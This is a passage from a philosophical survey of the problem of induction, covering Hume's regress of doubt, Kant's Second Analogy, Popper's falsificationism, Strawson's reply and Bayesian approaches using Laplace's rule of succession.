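Extra checks can even raise her confidence. If the figures are 0.8 and 0.3, and she starts out thinking each check is as likely to be unsound as sound, her confidence rises towards 0.6. In Peijnenburg and Atkinson's analysis, the difference that each further check makes shrinks to nothing.

A sceptic might ask where the clerk got 0.9 and 0.5. She presumably got them from her past record, and Hume's dilemma already applies to anyone who expects a past record to continue. The sceptic's objection then depends on that dilemma, and the regress adds nothing to it.

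### Does anyone have to keep checking?

Hume says that "we are oblig'd by our reason" to go on to each new doubt. The philosopher Ted Morris defends this step, arguing that stopping would be arbitrary. If the clerk should assess her sums because she is fallible, it would be dogmatic not to assess her judgment of herself as well, since she is fallible there too.

Millican thinks the obligation to consider our own reliability disappears once we try to carry it out. He imagines having to solve a quadratic equation, with $1,000 to lose if he gets it wrong. If he is worried about his answer, he should check the algebra, because thinking about his general reliability will not help him find the solution. Thinking about it is useful only if someone offers him insurance against the loss. Then he should look up his record, and if he has been right 95 per cent of the time, $50 is a fair price.

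If he wonders whether 95 per cent is correct, he should count again. Assessing his skill at making such estimates would help only if he also had a record of them. If he had often found that his estimates were 3 points too high, for example, he should lower this one to 92 per cent and pay up to $80. He should still keep his answer to the equation, since it remains far more likely than any other. If he then wondered how well he assesses his own estimates, he would almost certainly have no record to base an adjustment on.

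This is a good answer to Morris, because running out of evidence gives the clerk a reason to stop. Millican adds that Hume's own method counts against the regress. Hume says to judge reason by its record, and endless doubting has a terrible record, since it would make people abandon answers that are right more than nine times out of ten.

A sceptic could still insist that having no evidence about one's higher-level judgements is a reason to distrust everything that rests on them. But this argument no longer relies on arithmetic or on the mistakes people know they make. It is Sextus's demand that people prove a standard before they use it. Reid criticised the regress harshly but accepted that nobody can meet this demand. Owen notes in *Scepticism with regard to Reason* that Reid agreed with Hume that reason cannot defend reason.

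### What Hume did with the argument

Hume uses the regress to show that belief is a feeling produced by custom. If believing were purely a matter of thought, he argues, the regress would destroy every belief. But people can find no error in it and still go on believing, so belief must be something that reflection cannot destroy. He did not expect the regress to persuade anyone to give up their beliefs. Nobody has ever sincerely held that everything is uncertain, he says, because nature makes people judge just as it makes them breathe. He thinks belief survives because the thoughts become strained and faint after the first couple of steps, and so have little effect on what people feel.

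This evidence for his theory of belief depends on the regress argument being sound. If reason never required people to give up their beliefs, the fact that they keep them does not show that belief is a feeling.

The regress does not appear in the *Enquiry*. Millican conjectures that Hume saw the flaw when he tried to illustrate it, since the *Enquiry* is full of examples and there are hardly any good examples of doubt repeated beyond a few steps. Peijnenburg and Atkinson report another suggestion, that the philosopher Richard Price talked him out of it. Its absence proves little, because Hume left out much else and said he had been shortening and simplifying.

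The *Enquiry* contains better evidence that Hume had given up the regress argument. He rejects the demand that people prove their faculties reliable before using them, because they would have to use those faculties to do it. He recommends that people "review frequently our conclusions", which means rechecking their reasoning rather than assessing their own reliability as reasoners. He also says that the chief objection to abstract reasoning comes from puzzles about space and time, which would be odd if he still thought the regress worked. Without the regress, his policy of initially trusting our faculties no longer undermines itself.

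### Whether the sceptic refutes herself

At the end of his section on the regress, Hume discusses the objection that anyone who argues against reason is using it. According to this objection, if the sceptic's reasoning is strong, then reason has some authority, and if it is weak, it cannot overturn anything.

Hume thinks this objection is too quick, because the sceptic can borrow the authority that her opponents give to reason. He pictures reason as a queen whose enemy obtains a document, signed and sealed by the queen, declaring her unfit to rule. At first the document has as much authority as she does, but as it weakens her authority it also weakens its own, until neither has any left. Sextus similarly compared sceptical phrases to purgative drugs, which leave the body along with whatever they were meant to clear out.

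Philosophers today would call this a reductio, in which the sceptic assumes for the sake of argument that reason is trustworthy and derives the conclusion that it isn't. She does not contradict herself, because she need not believe her premises. But a reductio shows only that at least one of its assumptions is wrong. The sceptic assumes both that reason is trustworthy and that a reasoner must keep discounting her judgements for ever, so an opponent can accept the first assumption and reject the second.

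Hume adds that although the sceptic's argument eventually undermines itself, this should comfort nobody, because by then it will have undermined all other reasoning. As long as people trust reason at all, the sceptic can use it against them. Her opponents therefore have to find a mistake in her argument, and cannot dismiss it merely because she uses reason to make it.

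## Kant's reply that experience already requires the concept of cause

Hume had traced the idea of necessary connection to a feeling of expectation. Kant agreed that nobody could get the concept of cause by observing events. But he thought that without the concept, people would have only one sensation after another and could not observe events at all. If he is right, the sceptical argument goes wrong at its first step, because it assumes that someone could observe events and only then ask whether causes connect them.

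Kant wrote in 1783 that remembering Hume "first interrupted my dogmatic slumber". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant and Hume on Causality* (2008), Graciela De Pierris and Michael Friedman describe Kant's solution as a reversal of Hume's view that people derive the concept of cause from experience. For Kant, people use the concept to turn their perceptions into experience.

### Synthetic a priori judgements

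Hume divided claims into relations of ideas and matters of fact. Kant thought this division was incomplete. He called a judgement analytic if the concept of its subject contains its predicate. "All bodies are extended" is analytic because the concept of a body includes taking up space. A synthetic judgement adds something the concept does not contain, as in "all bodies are heavy".

Most synthetic judgements are empirical, but Kant held that people can know some of them a priori, such as the truths of arithmetic and the claim that every alteration has a cause. He agreed with Hume that this claim can be denied without contradiction, because the concept of an alteration does not contain the concept of a cause.

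Hume's case against demonstrating the Uniformity Principle rules out every a priori proof only if all such proofs work by finding a contradiction in the opposite view. Kant proposed another kind of proof, called a transcendental argument, which shows that a claim must hold if people are to have experience at all.

### Why Kant thought that perception needs concepts

Kant used "intuition" for what the senses supply about a particular thing, not for a hunch. He wrote in the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781) that "intuitions without concepts are blind". A woman with intuitions but no concepts would lack more than the word "loaf". She would have colours and smells without taking them to belong to one object that goes on existing when she looks away. So a sceptic who allows that she observes a brown loaf on the table has already allowed that she has some concepts. Whether infants and animals need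 concepts to perceive objects is partly a question for psychologists.

Kant thought that some concepts come from experience. In his lectures on logic, he describes someone forming the concept of a tree by comparing a spruce, a willow and a linden, noticing that they all have trunks, branches and leaves, and ignoring differences in size and shape. "Bread" would be a concept of this kind. But the person comparing the trees must already perceive them as objects, and Kant thought this requires twelve basic concepts, which he called categories. He derived them from the logical forms of judgement, and cause corresponds to the form "if this, then that".

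In its purely logical form, the concept of cause includes nothing about time. The Kant Lexicon's *Causality* gives the version that people can apply to what they perceive, in which a cause is something real that is always followed by something else.

Kant illustrates the difference the concept of cause makes with a stone in the sun. Someone may notice that whenever the sun shines on the stone for long enough, the stone gets warm. She is reporting her perceptions. If she says that the sun warms the stone, she claims that the warmth has to follow, and that everyone else should agree. Kant thought she could never learn this necessity from examples, since they show only what usually happens. Hume would accept this and conclude that she has no right to the stronger claim. To answer him, Kant needs to show that she cannot do without claims of this kind.

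### The house and the ship

Kant tries to show this in the Second Analogy, a section of the *Critique of Pure Reason*. Suppose someone looks at a house, first at the roof, then at the windows and then at the door. Her perceptions come one after another, but she does not think the roof existed before the door. When she watches a ship move downstream, her perceptions also come one after another, but this time she takes the ship's positions to have followed one another too. She therefore cannot tell from the series of perceptions alone that the ship moved and the house did not.

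An observer cannot check her perceptions against time itself to find out when each state of the ship occurred, because nobody perceives time itself.

Kant distinguishes seeing a house from seeing a ship move downstream by the order of the perceptions. An observer could have looked at the house from the door upwards or from left to right, but she could not have seen the ship downstream first and upstream afterwards. To take the ship's positions as successive, she has to think of their order as fixed by a rule, so that the later state follows from something in the earlier circumstances. Kant says that this is the concept of cause and effect.

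Kant needs only the claim that each change has some cause, which need not be the earlier state. The current, for example, might cause the ship to move downstream. Schopenhauer objected that day follows night without night causing day, but the earth's rotation causes that change, so the example is consistent with Kant's claim.

Kant also discusses causes that exist at the same time as their effects, such as a lead ball resting in the hollow it makes in a cushion. He argues that their order matters, not the length of time between them. If someone puts the ball on a smooth cushion, a hollow follows, but a hollow in a cushion does not produce a lead ball.

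Hutton (2021), in *Kant, Causation and Laws of Nature*, summarises the argument in four steps, roughly as follows:

1. A person can represent an event only if something makes the order of her perceptions non-arbitrary.
2. Only the concept of cause can do this, when she presupposes that the event has a cause.
3. So people must represent every event as having a cause.
4. So every event in the world of appearances, meaning the world as people experience it, has a cause.

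### Strawson's charge

In *The Bounds of Sense* (1966), Peter Strawson accused Kant of confusing two kinds of necessity. If the ship moved downstream, and light from both positions reached the watcher in the same way, then she must have seen the upstream position first. But this "must" depends on the ship having moved that way, and it does not follow that the ship had to. If someone posts a parcel before a letter and both travel equally fast, the parcel must arrive first, but nothing may have forced the sender to post it first. The American philosopher Arthur Lovejoy had made much the same charge in 1906, when he called Kant's step one of the "most spectacular" non sequiturs in the history of philosophy.

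Strawson's charge defeats Kant's argument if Kant's evidence for causes is that the perceptions could not have come in another order. But Kant also says that we must derive the order of our perceptions from the order of events. On this reading, the watcher starts by judging that the ship moved, and it follows from her judgement that she could not have seen the positions in reverse. Kant is asking what enables her to make that judgement. Hutton's four steps do not contain the mistake that Strawson describes.

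This makes the argument depend almost entirely on step 2, for which, as Hutton notes, Kant gives little explicit argument. Hutton supplies one by elimination. No empirical concept could fix the order of states in time, because people acquire empirical concepts through experience, which is what needs explaining. Mathematical concepts concern how things are composed, not how one state is connected to another. Of the categories, only cause puts states in a necessary order in time. So the argument relies on Kant's list of categories, and philosophers have long complained that the list looks arbitrary.

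A follower of Hume might say that the watcher needs no special concept, because she can look again and find the roof still there and the ship no longer upstream. But she then has to assume that the roof did not vanish and return while she was looking at the door. Hume himself thought that such assumptions rest on beliefs about causes, which custom supplies. Kant replies that custom, as Hume describes it, depends on having often seen one event follow another, and that she could not have seen even the first pair of events without the concept of cause.

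I think this is Kant's strongest point against Hume, but Hume has a way out.

Hume can say that custom starts from a repeated series of impressions, before people distinguish events in the world from changes in what they are looking at. He would then have to explain how people get from these impressions to the idea of a ship that moves whether or not anyone is watching.

Modern physics raises another difficulty for step 2. On the usual account of quantum mechanics, nothing determines exactly when a particular radioactive atom will decay. Yet physicists can date a decay by the click it causes in a detector. This suggests that people need some causal connections to put events in order, which is weaker than the claim that every event has a cause. Strawson also accepted a weaker conclusion than Kant's, that such considerations support some degree of causal order and regularity.

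### Stroud's objection

Step 3 is about how people must represent events, while step 4 is about the events themselves. In "Transcendental Arguments" (1968), Barry Stroud argued that arguments of this type tend to fail at this kind of transition. The sceptic can agree that nobody could have coherent experience without believing in causes, but reply that experience requires only the belief, which might still be false.

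One could close the gap by adding the principle that a claim is meaningful only if people can find out whether it is true. It would then follow that if doubts about causes are meaningful, people can settle them. But anyone justified in accepting this principle could use it directly against the sceptic, without the transcendental argument.

Kant closes the gap in another way. He says that the house is "not a thing in itself, but only an appearance", meaning an object as it exists for minds like ours. Whatever must be true of objects for us to experience them is therefore true of all appearances. But the argument does not apply to things as they are apart from our experience, which Kant says we cannot know. A sceptic may feel that this concedes most of her case. Kant would reply that people who talk about loaves and ships were only ever talking about appearances, and that appearances are not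 private illusions, since the same rules hold for everyone.

Without this doctrine, the argument shows at most that the belief in causes is indispensable. Hume already thought that people cannot help expecting like effects from like causes. Kant makes the stronger claim that someone who did not believe in causes could not even think that a ship had moved. So a sceptic who suspends every belief about causes cannot report what happened on the river, though she can still report how things seem to her. Kant argues in the Refutation of Idealism that she could not put even her own inner states in order without perceiving lasting things in space, but Stroud's question arises again there.

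### Whether like causes have like effects

Suppose that Kant's argument succeeds. How much it helps with induction depends on what he means by a cause. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Kant and Hume on Causality*, De Pierris and Friedman report a distinction that Lewis White Beck drew between two principles:

- **Weak:** every event has some cause ("every-event-some-cause").
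- **Strong:** the same kind of cause always has the same kind of effect ("same-cause-same-effect").

The weak principle could be true even if bread nourished people today and poisoned them tomorrow, as long as something caused each result. So it gives the woman no reason to expect the next loaf to nourish her. For that she needs the strong principle, which connects past cases with future ones.

Beck thought that Kant meant to prove only the weak principle in the Second Analogy, and did not seriously disagree with Hume about the strong one. Gerd Buchdahl held a similar view. Vatansever (2018) explains in *Kant's Response to Hume in the Second Analogy* that Buchdahl took the principle that every event has a cause to be a "guide-line" for finding laws, with no guarantee that there are any to find. On Buchdahl's reading, particular laws are generalisations from experience that gain a kind of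 necessity only when people fit them into a system. Henry Allison agreed that the Second Analogy secures only an objective order of events in time.

The ship example supports this reading, since the watcher seems to need only the thought that something caused the movement in order to think of it as an event. Kant also says that people must consult experience to learn particular laws.

Friedman replies that causation, as Kant understands it, always involves laws. Kant says in the Second Analogy that an event follows "always and necessarily" on its condition, and only kinds of events can always follow one another. Friedman and De Pierris argue that Kant's principles serve the same function as Hume's Uniformity Principle and turn merely observed regularities into necessary laws.

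The main example is gravity. Kant starts with Kepler's rules, which describe how the planets appear to move. He then applies laws of motion that he thinks he can prove a priori, such as the equality of action and reaction, and arrives at Newton's law of gravitation. People need observation to discover this law, but the law is necessary because of the a priori laws that support it. Later physics has weakened the example, because Kant also claimed to prove a priori that gravity acts immediately across empty space, which Einstein's theory denies.

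Allison objects that if people could experience events only by means of particular laws, they could not notice an event without knowing its cause. But people often notice that the lights have gone out before they know why. Hutton thinks this confuses the claim that a law governs an event with the claim that people know the law, because a law nobody has discovered can still govern an event.

Hutton thinks the two principles are the same for Kant, because lawfulness is part of his concept of a cause. Kant writes in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that "the concept of causality brings with it that of laws", and elsewhere that a cause operating without any law would be a contradiction. The textual evidence for this reading is strong, but the reading makes Kant's argument less useful against Hume. Hutton imagines an opponent who uses the concept of a "shmause", which is just like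 a cause except that it need not follow a law, and who can then accept that every event has a shmause. Hutton answers that Kant's list of categories contains no such concept, but he grants that Kant never argues for building lawfulness into the concept of cause.

Even the strong principle, that the same kinds of cause have the same effects, does not justify the woman's expectation about the next loaf, because it does not specify which kinds matter. A new loaf that looks like the old ones but differs in some hidden respect may fall under a different law. Hutton concludes that the principle is "insufficient to ground inductive reasoning". Vatansever also denies that the existence of laws guarantees that nature is uniform, and thinks that nothing Kant says rules out a causal relation that occurs only once. If every law had only one instance, nobody could learn anything from repetition.

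Kant saw part of this problem. In the *Critique of the Power of Judgement* (1790), he says that as far as anyone can tell a priori, nature might contain infinitely many different laws. Investigators therefore have to assume that its laws form a system they can grasp. He calls this kind of assumption regulative, meaning that it guides inquiry but does not give knowledge that nature is that way. So it does not answer Hume, who had asked what entitles people to make it.

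## Replies that reject the demand for a justification of induction

Kant left Hume's question about induction open, and in the twentieth century several philosophers argued that it does not need an answer. Karl Popper thought that science never uses induction and so does not need to justify it. Strawson thought that using induction is part of what people mean by "reasonable", so there is nothing left to justify. Others held that inquiry has to start from assumptions that nobody has an argument for.

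### Popper's account of science without induction

At a meeting in London in 1935, Bertrand Russell argued that science needs a principle of induction that cannot itself rest on induction. Popper told the audience that he did not believe in induction at all, and they took it for a joke and clapped. In *Realism and the Aim of Science* (1996), drafted in the 1950s, he explains that he meant scientific theories are guesses, which nobody has to infer from observations. In his view, science can therefore survive Hume's argument that such inferences have no justification.

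Popper accepted Hume's argument but worried that people would dismiss the charge of circularity as a logical puzzle like "This sentence is false". Norton, in *The Rise and Fall of Karl Popper's Anti-inductivism*, explains that Popper therefore restated the argument as a regress. To infer a law of nature from experience, a scientist needs a principle of induction. That principle is itself a claim about the world, so she would have to infer it from experience too, which would require a higher principle, and so on without end.

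In place of induction, Popper put a cycle of guessing and testing. Someone conjectures that all bread nourishes people. She deduces that the loaf on the table will nourish whoever eats it, and somebody eats it. If he falls ill, she can reason as follows:

1. If all bread nourishes people, this loaf will nourish him.
2. This loaf did not nourish him.
3. So not all bread nourishes people.

This form of argument, called modus tollens, is a valid deduction from an observation to a conclusion about a general claim, and it does not assume that the future resembles the past. If the loaf does nourish him, she cannot deduce that her conjecture is true, however many good loaves follow. Observations can therefore refute a general claim but not establish one. Popper mentions a French case of mass poisoning from ergot, a fungus that grows on grain, as a reminder that ordinary bread can become poisonous.

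In Popper's terms, a theory is corroborated to the extent that it has survived severe tests. A test is severe if people would have expected a different result without the theory. His model case was Einstein's general theory of relativity, which implies that starlight bends as it passes close to the sun. Astronomers who measured starlight during the eclipse of 1919 might have found no bending, but they did. Popper gave no credit for merely collecting favourable cases, because people can do that for almost anything. He remarks that most superstitions have vast amounts of inductive evidence behind them.

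Popper held that corroboration gives a reason to prefer a theory to its rivals, but no reason to think it true or even probable. He compared this to choosing between two witnesses who contradict each other. After cross-examining them, people may reasonably prefer one while still assuming that both are somewhat biased.

Refutation is less simple in practice than modus tollens suggests, since the butter may have made the man ill. Danny Frederick, who defends Popper's theory of science, discusses this in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction* (2020). When a prediction fails, the mistake may be in the theory, in the other assumptions, or in the report of what happened. Popper let scientists revise any of these, provided that the revision solves some problem besides removing the conflict.

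Hans Reichenbach objected that nobody is ever certain of an observation, so a refutation is only as probable as the observation behind it. Norton describes a case that supports this objection. In 1925 the American physicist Dayton Miller reported an experiment that contradicted special relativity. Einstein agreed that the theory would fall if the result held up, but he saw practically no chance that Miller was right and said he would happily bet against it. Deciding which observations to distrust seems to require the kind of weighing of evidence that Popper wanted to avoid.

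### Which theory to act on

Scientists testing a theory can learn as much from a false prediction as from a true one, but people who have to act on a prediction need it to be true. Suppose a bridge has carried lorries of up to 40 tonnes for thirty years, and tomorrow a 60-tonne transporter needs to cross it. On hypothesis A, the bridge can bear 80 tonnes, and on hypothesis B, it will collapse under anything over 50. Nobody has refuted either hypothesis, because nothing heavier than 40 tonnes has ever crossed. The engineer can rule out any hypothesis on which the bridge would already have collapsed, but this does not help her choose between A and B.

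The American philosopher Wesley Salmon raised this difficulty with Popper for years. In *Rational Prediction* (1981), he points out that infinitely many general claims usually fit whatever people have observed. If people could pick any of these claims, they could predict anything.

Popper answered that the engineer should act on the best-tested theory. He agreed that she should not *rely* on it, since nobody can show that any theory is reliable. But she has to do something, and the rational choice is the theory that has stood up best to criticism. If A follows from a theory of steel beams that engineers have tested on hundreds of structures, loading some until they broke, and B is a colleague's hunch, she should let the transporter cross.

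Few people would dispute this advice, but Salmon argues that Popper's own view gives him no basis for it. Popper insisted that a theory's corroboration is a report on its past, which "could not be used to predict future performance". If so, the engineer can learn nothing about how A will perform tomorrow from the tests it has passed. If she can learn something from them, she is using induction, because she is inferring unobserved cases from observed ones.

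John Watkins, whose reply Popper endorsed, said that someone choosing between hypotheses should pick the better-corroborated one because she has nothing else to go on. Salmon answered that she could also toss a coin or pick the hypothesis that takes fewer letters to write down. Watkins must mean that she has no other *rational* basis for choosing, but he has not shown that corroboration is a rational basis either. Popper said that he knew of nothing more rational than a well-conducted critical discussion. Salmon replied that if Hume's sceptic is right, every method of prediction is equally unfounded, and people could defend predictions from fortune cookies in the same words.

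Popper also pointed out that theories have consequences for the future, whereas statements about corroboration do not. Salmon accepts this but compares the advice to choose well-corroborated theories with a "No smoking" sign. The sign makes no prediction, yet it affects what happens in the room. In the same way, anyone who follows Popper's advice acts on some predictions and ignores others, and needs a reason to follow the advice.

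Some rivals to A have exactly the same test record. One is C, the claim that the beam theory is correct until midnight tonight, after which every bridge can bear only half as much. Popper could reject C because it solves no problem that A leaves unsolved, and that is a fair objection to C as an explanation. But the engineer wants to know whether the bridge will hold, and C's artificiality matters to her only if artificial theories are less likely to be right about tomorrow.

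Popper saw this danger, and in *Realism and the Aim of Science* he agrees that his own theory would break down if he treated a theory's past survival as a sign of future survival. He says he would bet that the sun will rise tomorrow, but not that Newton's or Einstein's mechanics will survive future criticism. These bets differ, because people often go on using a refuted theory where it is accurate enough. But the engineer needs to make the first kind of bet, and Popper's only reason for making it is that the laws of motion are the best available. He adds that a true law of nature will hold tomorrow, since otherwise nobody should call it a law. This is true by definition, but it does not help anyone find out whether the beam theory is such a law.

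Corroboration does not rely on induction as long as it is only a record of tests. But Popper does rely on induction when he recommends acting on that record. He also relies on it when he says that people generally have reason to believe that the better-corroborated of two theories is nearer the truth, at least if being nearer the truth makes a theory more likely to be right about tomorrow's loads.

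Frederick agrees that Popper's advice conflicts with Popper's rejection of induction, and he gives up the advice. He thinks reason permits people to act on the best-tested theory and also to act against it, as scientists do whenever they try to refute it. He says that Galileo built a telescope although the most advanced optical theory of the day ruled it out. This position is consistent, but it permits the engineer to send a bus over a bridge that should collapse according to every well-tested theory. Frederick remarks that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies need not jump out of a tenth-storey window. That is true, but she presumably chooses a safer experiment because she expects the law to hold.

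Governments face the engineer's problem on a larger scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for them, uses phrases such as "virtually certain", meaning a probability of 99 to 100 per cent. Norton doubts that the panel could persuade governments to act if it could say only that nobody had refuted a theory yet.

Popper agrees with much of what someone who doubts reason altogether thinks. In the usual sense of "know", he says, a person knows something only if she has sufficient reason to be certain of it, and science contains no such knowledge. He can add that the doubter does not need to certify her reasoning before she criticises theories. Her criticisms are guesses too, and she can criticise them in turn indefinitely. This regress is harmless because she is not trying to prove anything. But Popper's method depends on deduction, so if she also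 doubts modus tollens, she cannot tell which theories her observations refute.

### Strawson and the meaning of "reasonable"

Strawson, unlike Popper, thought that people use induction all the time and are right to. In *Introduction to Logical Theory* (1952), he imagines asking a man for his grounds for a general belief. If the man says that he has come across innumerable cases in varied circumstances and never met an exception, people would accept his answer. Strawson thought that this is what it is to have strong evidence for a generalisation, and that "being reasonable" here means matching one's degree of belief to the strength of the evidence. On his view, it is therefore trivially true that relying on induction is reasonable.

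Strawson compares asking whether induction is justified to asking whether the law is legal. A court can decide whether a particular act is legal by consulting the law, but it has no further law by which to decide whether the legal system as a whole is legal. Similarly, people can use inductive standards to judge whether three loaves are enough evidence about bread in general, but they have nothing further by which to judge the standards themselves. If they try the standards of deduction, they are demanding that induction turn out to be "really a kind of deduction", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him.

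Strawson did not think that this guarantees that induction will work. Peter Hutcheson, in *Vindicating Strawson* (1985), draws attention to an argument that Strawson's critics neglect. Suppose every regularity people have observed breaks down tomorrow. Their inductions will fail, but once they notice the chaos, it will be reasonable for them to expect more of it, because their evidence supports this. Strawson concluded that induction is reasonable however the world turns out, though its success depends on what the world is like. He thought that philosophers who ask what the universe must be like for induction to be rational confuse its rationality with its success.

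In a passage Hutcheson quotes, Salmon objected in 1957 that on Strawson's view empirical knowledge is "at bottom, a matter of convention". He argued that other people might adopt other standards, and nobody could show that ours are better for finding out facts. Hutcheson replies with another of Strawson's arguments, that people need induction to judge a rival method of prediction. If the method keeps failing, they have no reason to use it, and if it keeps succeeding, its record gives them inductive support for relying on it.

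This reply assumes that a good record is a reason to expect success. Followers of counter-induction, who expect the opposite of whatever has happened so far, would disagree. Elliott Sober notes that counter-induction has done badly, but by its followers' standards that is a reason to expect it to do well from now on.

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour made a more direct objection in 1998, which the Stanford Encyclopedia presents as the main one. Someone who asks for a justification wants a reason to think that the conclusion is probably true. Learning that her inference meets the usual standards gives the woman with the loaf such a reason only if inferences that meet them usually lead to the truth. To use Strawson's legal comparison, nobody can sensibly ask whether a legal system is legal, but people can ask whether it is just or whether it prevents crime. Similarly, Hume could grant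 that inductive beliefs are "reasonable" and still ask whether they tend to be true. Strawson accepts that this question makes sense.

### Assumptions that need no argument

A defender of Strawson might ask what sort of reason BonJour would accept. In a remark published in 1953, Ludwig Wittgenstein asked something similar about a person who thinks that information about the past gives no grounds for beliefs about the future: "If these are not grounds, then what are grounds?" He thought that anyone who rejects such grounds must be able to say what would count as grounds. The sceptic can probably meet this challenge by answering that a good argument for the Uniformity Principle would count. Her request is still meaningful even if nobody can satisfy it.

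Wittgenstein also thought that some principles are so basic that people do not need to argue for them. He called them hinges, because inquiry turns on them as a door turns on its hinges. An engineer who tests a beam assumes that steel will not change its nature overnight. She could try to test that too, but she would have to assume something else to do so.

In 2004, Crispin Wright developed this idea into what he calls entitlement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, an entitlement is a rational right to hold a claim without having to base it on an argument, and Wright thinks people are entitled to hold the Uniformity Principle. If he is right, the woman does not have to answer Hume before expecting her breakfast to nourish her.

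Russell tried to state the assumptions behind induction in full. In 1912 he had written that people must either accept the principle of induction on its own "intrinsic evidence" or give up justifying their expectations about the future. Howard Sankey, in *How not to know the principle of induction* (2021), argues that this appeal to intrinsic evidence fails because Russell's principle is about probability. If probability means degrees of belief, people may know the principle a priori, but it is unclear why that should give them confidence about the world outside their minds, and if it means objective probability, they cannot know the principle a priori.

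By 1948 Russell had replaced the principle with five postulates, which he thought experience could not make even probable. According to one, people can often infer something about a whole series of events from one or two of its members, as when they follow the path of a billiard ball. Another was meant to rule out action at a distance. Norton objects that postulates this specific are likely to reflect the physics of their day, and that quantum mechanics has made an aversion to action at a distance look quaint. The American philosopher Arthur Burks later suggested that there may be several sets of postulates, corresponding to different inductive methods.

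Salmon thought that accepting postulates nobody can justify makes scientific method "a matter of faith". The objection is stronger if, as Burks suggested, there are several sets of postulates to choose from, because a person then needs a reason to choose one. Defenders of hinges face the same difficulty. They need a way to tell which assumptions qualify, since an astrologer might say that the influence of the planets is one of his hinges. They cannot appeal to the Uniformity Principle's success in science, since that would be an induction. If they say instead that all inquiry depends on the principle, they face Stroud's objection to Kant, that a belief people cannot do without may still be false.

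These philosophers can tell someone who doubts reason altogether that she need not show a capacity to be reliable before she uses it. Wittgenstein could add that she has to take a good deal for granted to doubt at all, including what her words mean. She can accept all this and still wonder whether her most reasonable beliefs are mostly false, and none of these philosophers gives her an argument that they are not.

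These replies also don't answer Hume's claim that habit, not reasoning, produces people's expectations. Habit alone might lead a woman to expect the next loaf to nourish her, even if her evidence happens to support that expectation. By Strawson's standards, it is reasonable to believe what she believes. But Valaris's case of Tom and the demon's mark suggests that, to be justified, she may also have to believe it because of the evidence.

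## Attempts to prove that inductive conclusions are probable

Millican noticed that Hume's dilemma leaves room for an a priori proof that the next loaf will *probably* nourish. Such a proof would show that, given the loaves people have already eaten, a poisonous one is possible but unlikely. A person would then need only her memories and some mathematics, not the Uniformity Principle.

### From past draws to the next one

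In Hume's day, mathematicians could already reason from a known cause to its likely effects. If six in ten balls in an urn are white, and someone draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, the probability of two white balls is 0.6 × 0.6, or 0.36. Induction goes the other way, from the draws to the contents of the urn. The English clergyman Thomas Bayes worked out how to do this in an essay that appeared in 1764, after his death. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he may have written it in direct response to Hume's *Enquiry*.

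Let P(H) be the prior probability of a hypothesis, meaning its probability before anyone takes the evidence into account, and let P(E | H) be the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. The probability that H and E are both true is P(H) × P(E | H). It is also P(E) × P(H | E), since it makes no difference which of the two a person considers first. Setting these equal and dividing by P(E) gives Bayes' rule:

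P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

Suppose a friend tosses a coin to choose between two urns, one with 90 per cent white balls and one with 50 per cent. Each has a prior probability of 0.5. If the first ball drawn is white, the probability of the 90 per cent urn rises to 0.45/0.70, or about 0.64. After ten white balls in a row, it rises above 0.99. Someone who changes her degrees of belief in this way whenever she learns something is conditionalising.

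Usually nobody knows in advance which proportions are possible. Bayes and, after him, the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every proportion from 0 to 1 as equally probable beforehand. Laplace derived his rule of succession from this assumption. If *k* of *n* draws have been white, the rule gives a probability of (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2) that the next will be white.

One way to see why is to picture a line from 0 to 1 with a point marked at random to represent the unknown proportion of white balls. Drawing a ball is then like marking another random point and counting the ball as white if that point falls to the left of the first. After *n* draws the line has *n* + 1 points and *n* + 2 gaps, including the gaps at each end. The observer knows the order of the points but not their positions, and the same random process produces them all, so for her the next point is equally likely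 to fall in any gap. If *k* points lie to the left of the first mark, so do *k* + 1 gaps, and the probability that the next ball is white is (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is Laplace's formula.

After 90 white balls in 100 draws, the rule of succession gives a probability of 91/102, or about 0.89, that the next ball is white. After 100 in 100 it gives 0.99, and a black ball always remains possible. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (Martin, Prim and colleagues, 2026) quotes Laplace's example. Taking recorded history as 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he put the odds that the sun would rise again at 1,826,214 to 1. He added that the odds were far higher for anyone who understood what regulates the days and seasons.

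The rule gives much lower probabilities to general claims. After *n* white balls and no others, the probability that the next *m* will all be white is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). After 100 white balls, this is about a half for the next 100 and about one in a hundred for the next 10,000. So the woman can be confident that her breakfast will nourish her while being almost certain that some bread somewhere will not nourish. She can avoid this by giving the law that every ball is white a prior probability of one half, and spreading the other half evenly over the possible proportions of white balls. A hundred white balls then raise the law's probability to 101/102, but she has to choose that prior before she draws any balls.

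### How much depends on the prior

The table gives three sets of probabilities for two draws, and the resulting probability of a second white ball after a first.

| Colours drawn | Every sequence equally probable | Every proportion equally probable | Two white and two black balls, not replaced |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| White, white | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| White, black | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Black, white | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
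| Black, black | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| White again after one white | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The middle column is Laplace's. In the last column, the observer knows that the urn started with two balls of each colour, so she is right to think that drawing a white ball makes another less likely. The first column treats all sequences as equally probable, so the observer learns nothing from the draws. Of the sequences that begin with a thousand white balls, half continue with a white ball and half with a black one, so the next ball is equally likely to be either colour.

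All three people apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same observation. They disagree about the second ball because they began with different priors, so anyone who wants to prove that induction makes its conclusions probable must also prove that some priors are better than others.

Laplace relied on the Principle of Indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to hypotheses when there is no reason to favour any of them. But someone with no reason to favour any proportion of white balls presumably has no reason to favour any sequence of colours either, and applying the principle to sequences gives a different answer from applying it to proportions. The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed applying the principle only to the alternatives that are most basic in the order of explanation. This would favour Laplace, because the proportion of white balls helps to explain the sequence of colours.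 The proposal works well for urns, but a sceptic need not grant that a series of loaves depends on anything like a fixed proportion.

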